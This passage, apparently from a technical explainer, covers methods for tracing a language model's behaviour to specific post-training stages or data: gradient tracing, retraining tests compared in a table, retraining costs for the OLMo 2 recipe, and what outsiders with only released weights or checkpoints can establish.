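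Methods that trace behaviour to individual examples have similar problems. *Traceprop* (2026) points out that gradient-based tracing after training takes one or two extra passes over the data, often requiring more computation than the fine-tuning run, and proposes recording the gradients during training instead. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause during GRPO training and tried to trace it. Ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method for two of three seeds. A tracing method should therefore outperform that ranking before anyone retrains a model to check its results.

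### Choosing a test

| Test | Training needed | What it can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the stage | None for the last stage; all later stages for an earlier one | Whether the final behaviour depends on the stage | Whether the data, objective or settings are responsible |
| Change the stage's data | The stage and any later ones, plus the two controls | Whether that data contributes to the behaviour | Whether other data would produce it too |
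| Change its objective | The same, plus a search for each objective's learning rate | Whether the loss matters when the examples are the same | Whether the result holds with other data |
| Use LoRA instead of full training | The stage, with much less memory | Whether the data and objective can produce the behaviour | Whether full training produces it in the same way |
| Estimate without retraining | None, but a record of every step | Which stages are worth testing by retraining | Whether the estimate is right for this model |

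The amount of retraining needed depends heavily on which stage is suspected. In the OLMo 2 1B recipe, DPO takes 2,905 updates and SFT takes 13,466. With both controls included, testing a change to the DPO data takes about 8,700 updates, while testing a change to the SFT data and following it through DPO takes about 49,000.

A sensible first step is to test the checkpoint from before the suspected stage, which requires no training if the developer has released it. If the behaviour is already there at full strength, changing the stage's data is unlikely to remove it. If the behaviour is weaker or absent, LoRA runs can narrow down the suspected data before a full rerun. Retraining with a different objective is worthwhile only when the question is about DPO or SFT itself, since a developer who wants to remove a behaviour usually needs to know which data to change.

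### What an outsider can do with only the final weights

Someone with only the final weights can measure a behaviour and find the prompts that trigger it, but can't tell which training stage produced it. If the developer has also released the base model, that person can measure the combined effect of all the post-training stages. Fine-tuning that base model on public data can show that a certain kind of data is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the developer used such data.

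Current methods can barely detect training data from a model's weights. For *WildTrace*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that estimates stage effects) held back some examples from each stage of their Olmo 3 7B training, then tested 12 methods for telling training examples from held-back ones. Given random pairs of one training example and one held-back example, the best method picked the training example 52.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Its best result was 61.8%, for question-answering examples from SFT. Even a reliable detector would show only that the model had seen an example, not that the example caused the behaviour.

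Outsiders can run the same experiments as the developer on fully open models. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, quotes Goodfire's researchers saying they could change one part of the Olmo pipeline and measure the effect against the official checkpoints. For other models, the most useful things to request from the developer are the checkpoints from before and after the suspected stage. These show whether the behaviour changed during that stage, though not which data was responsible. The developer can then do the retraining without publishing the data.
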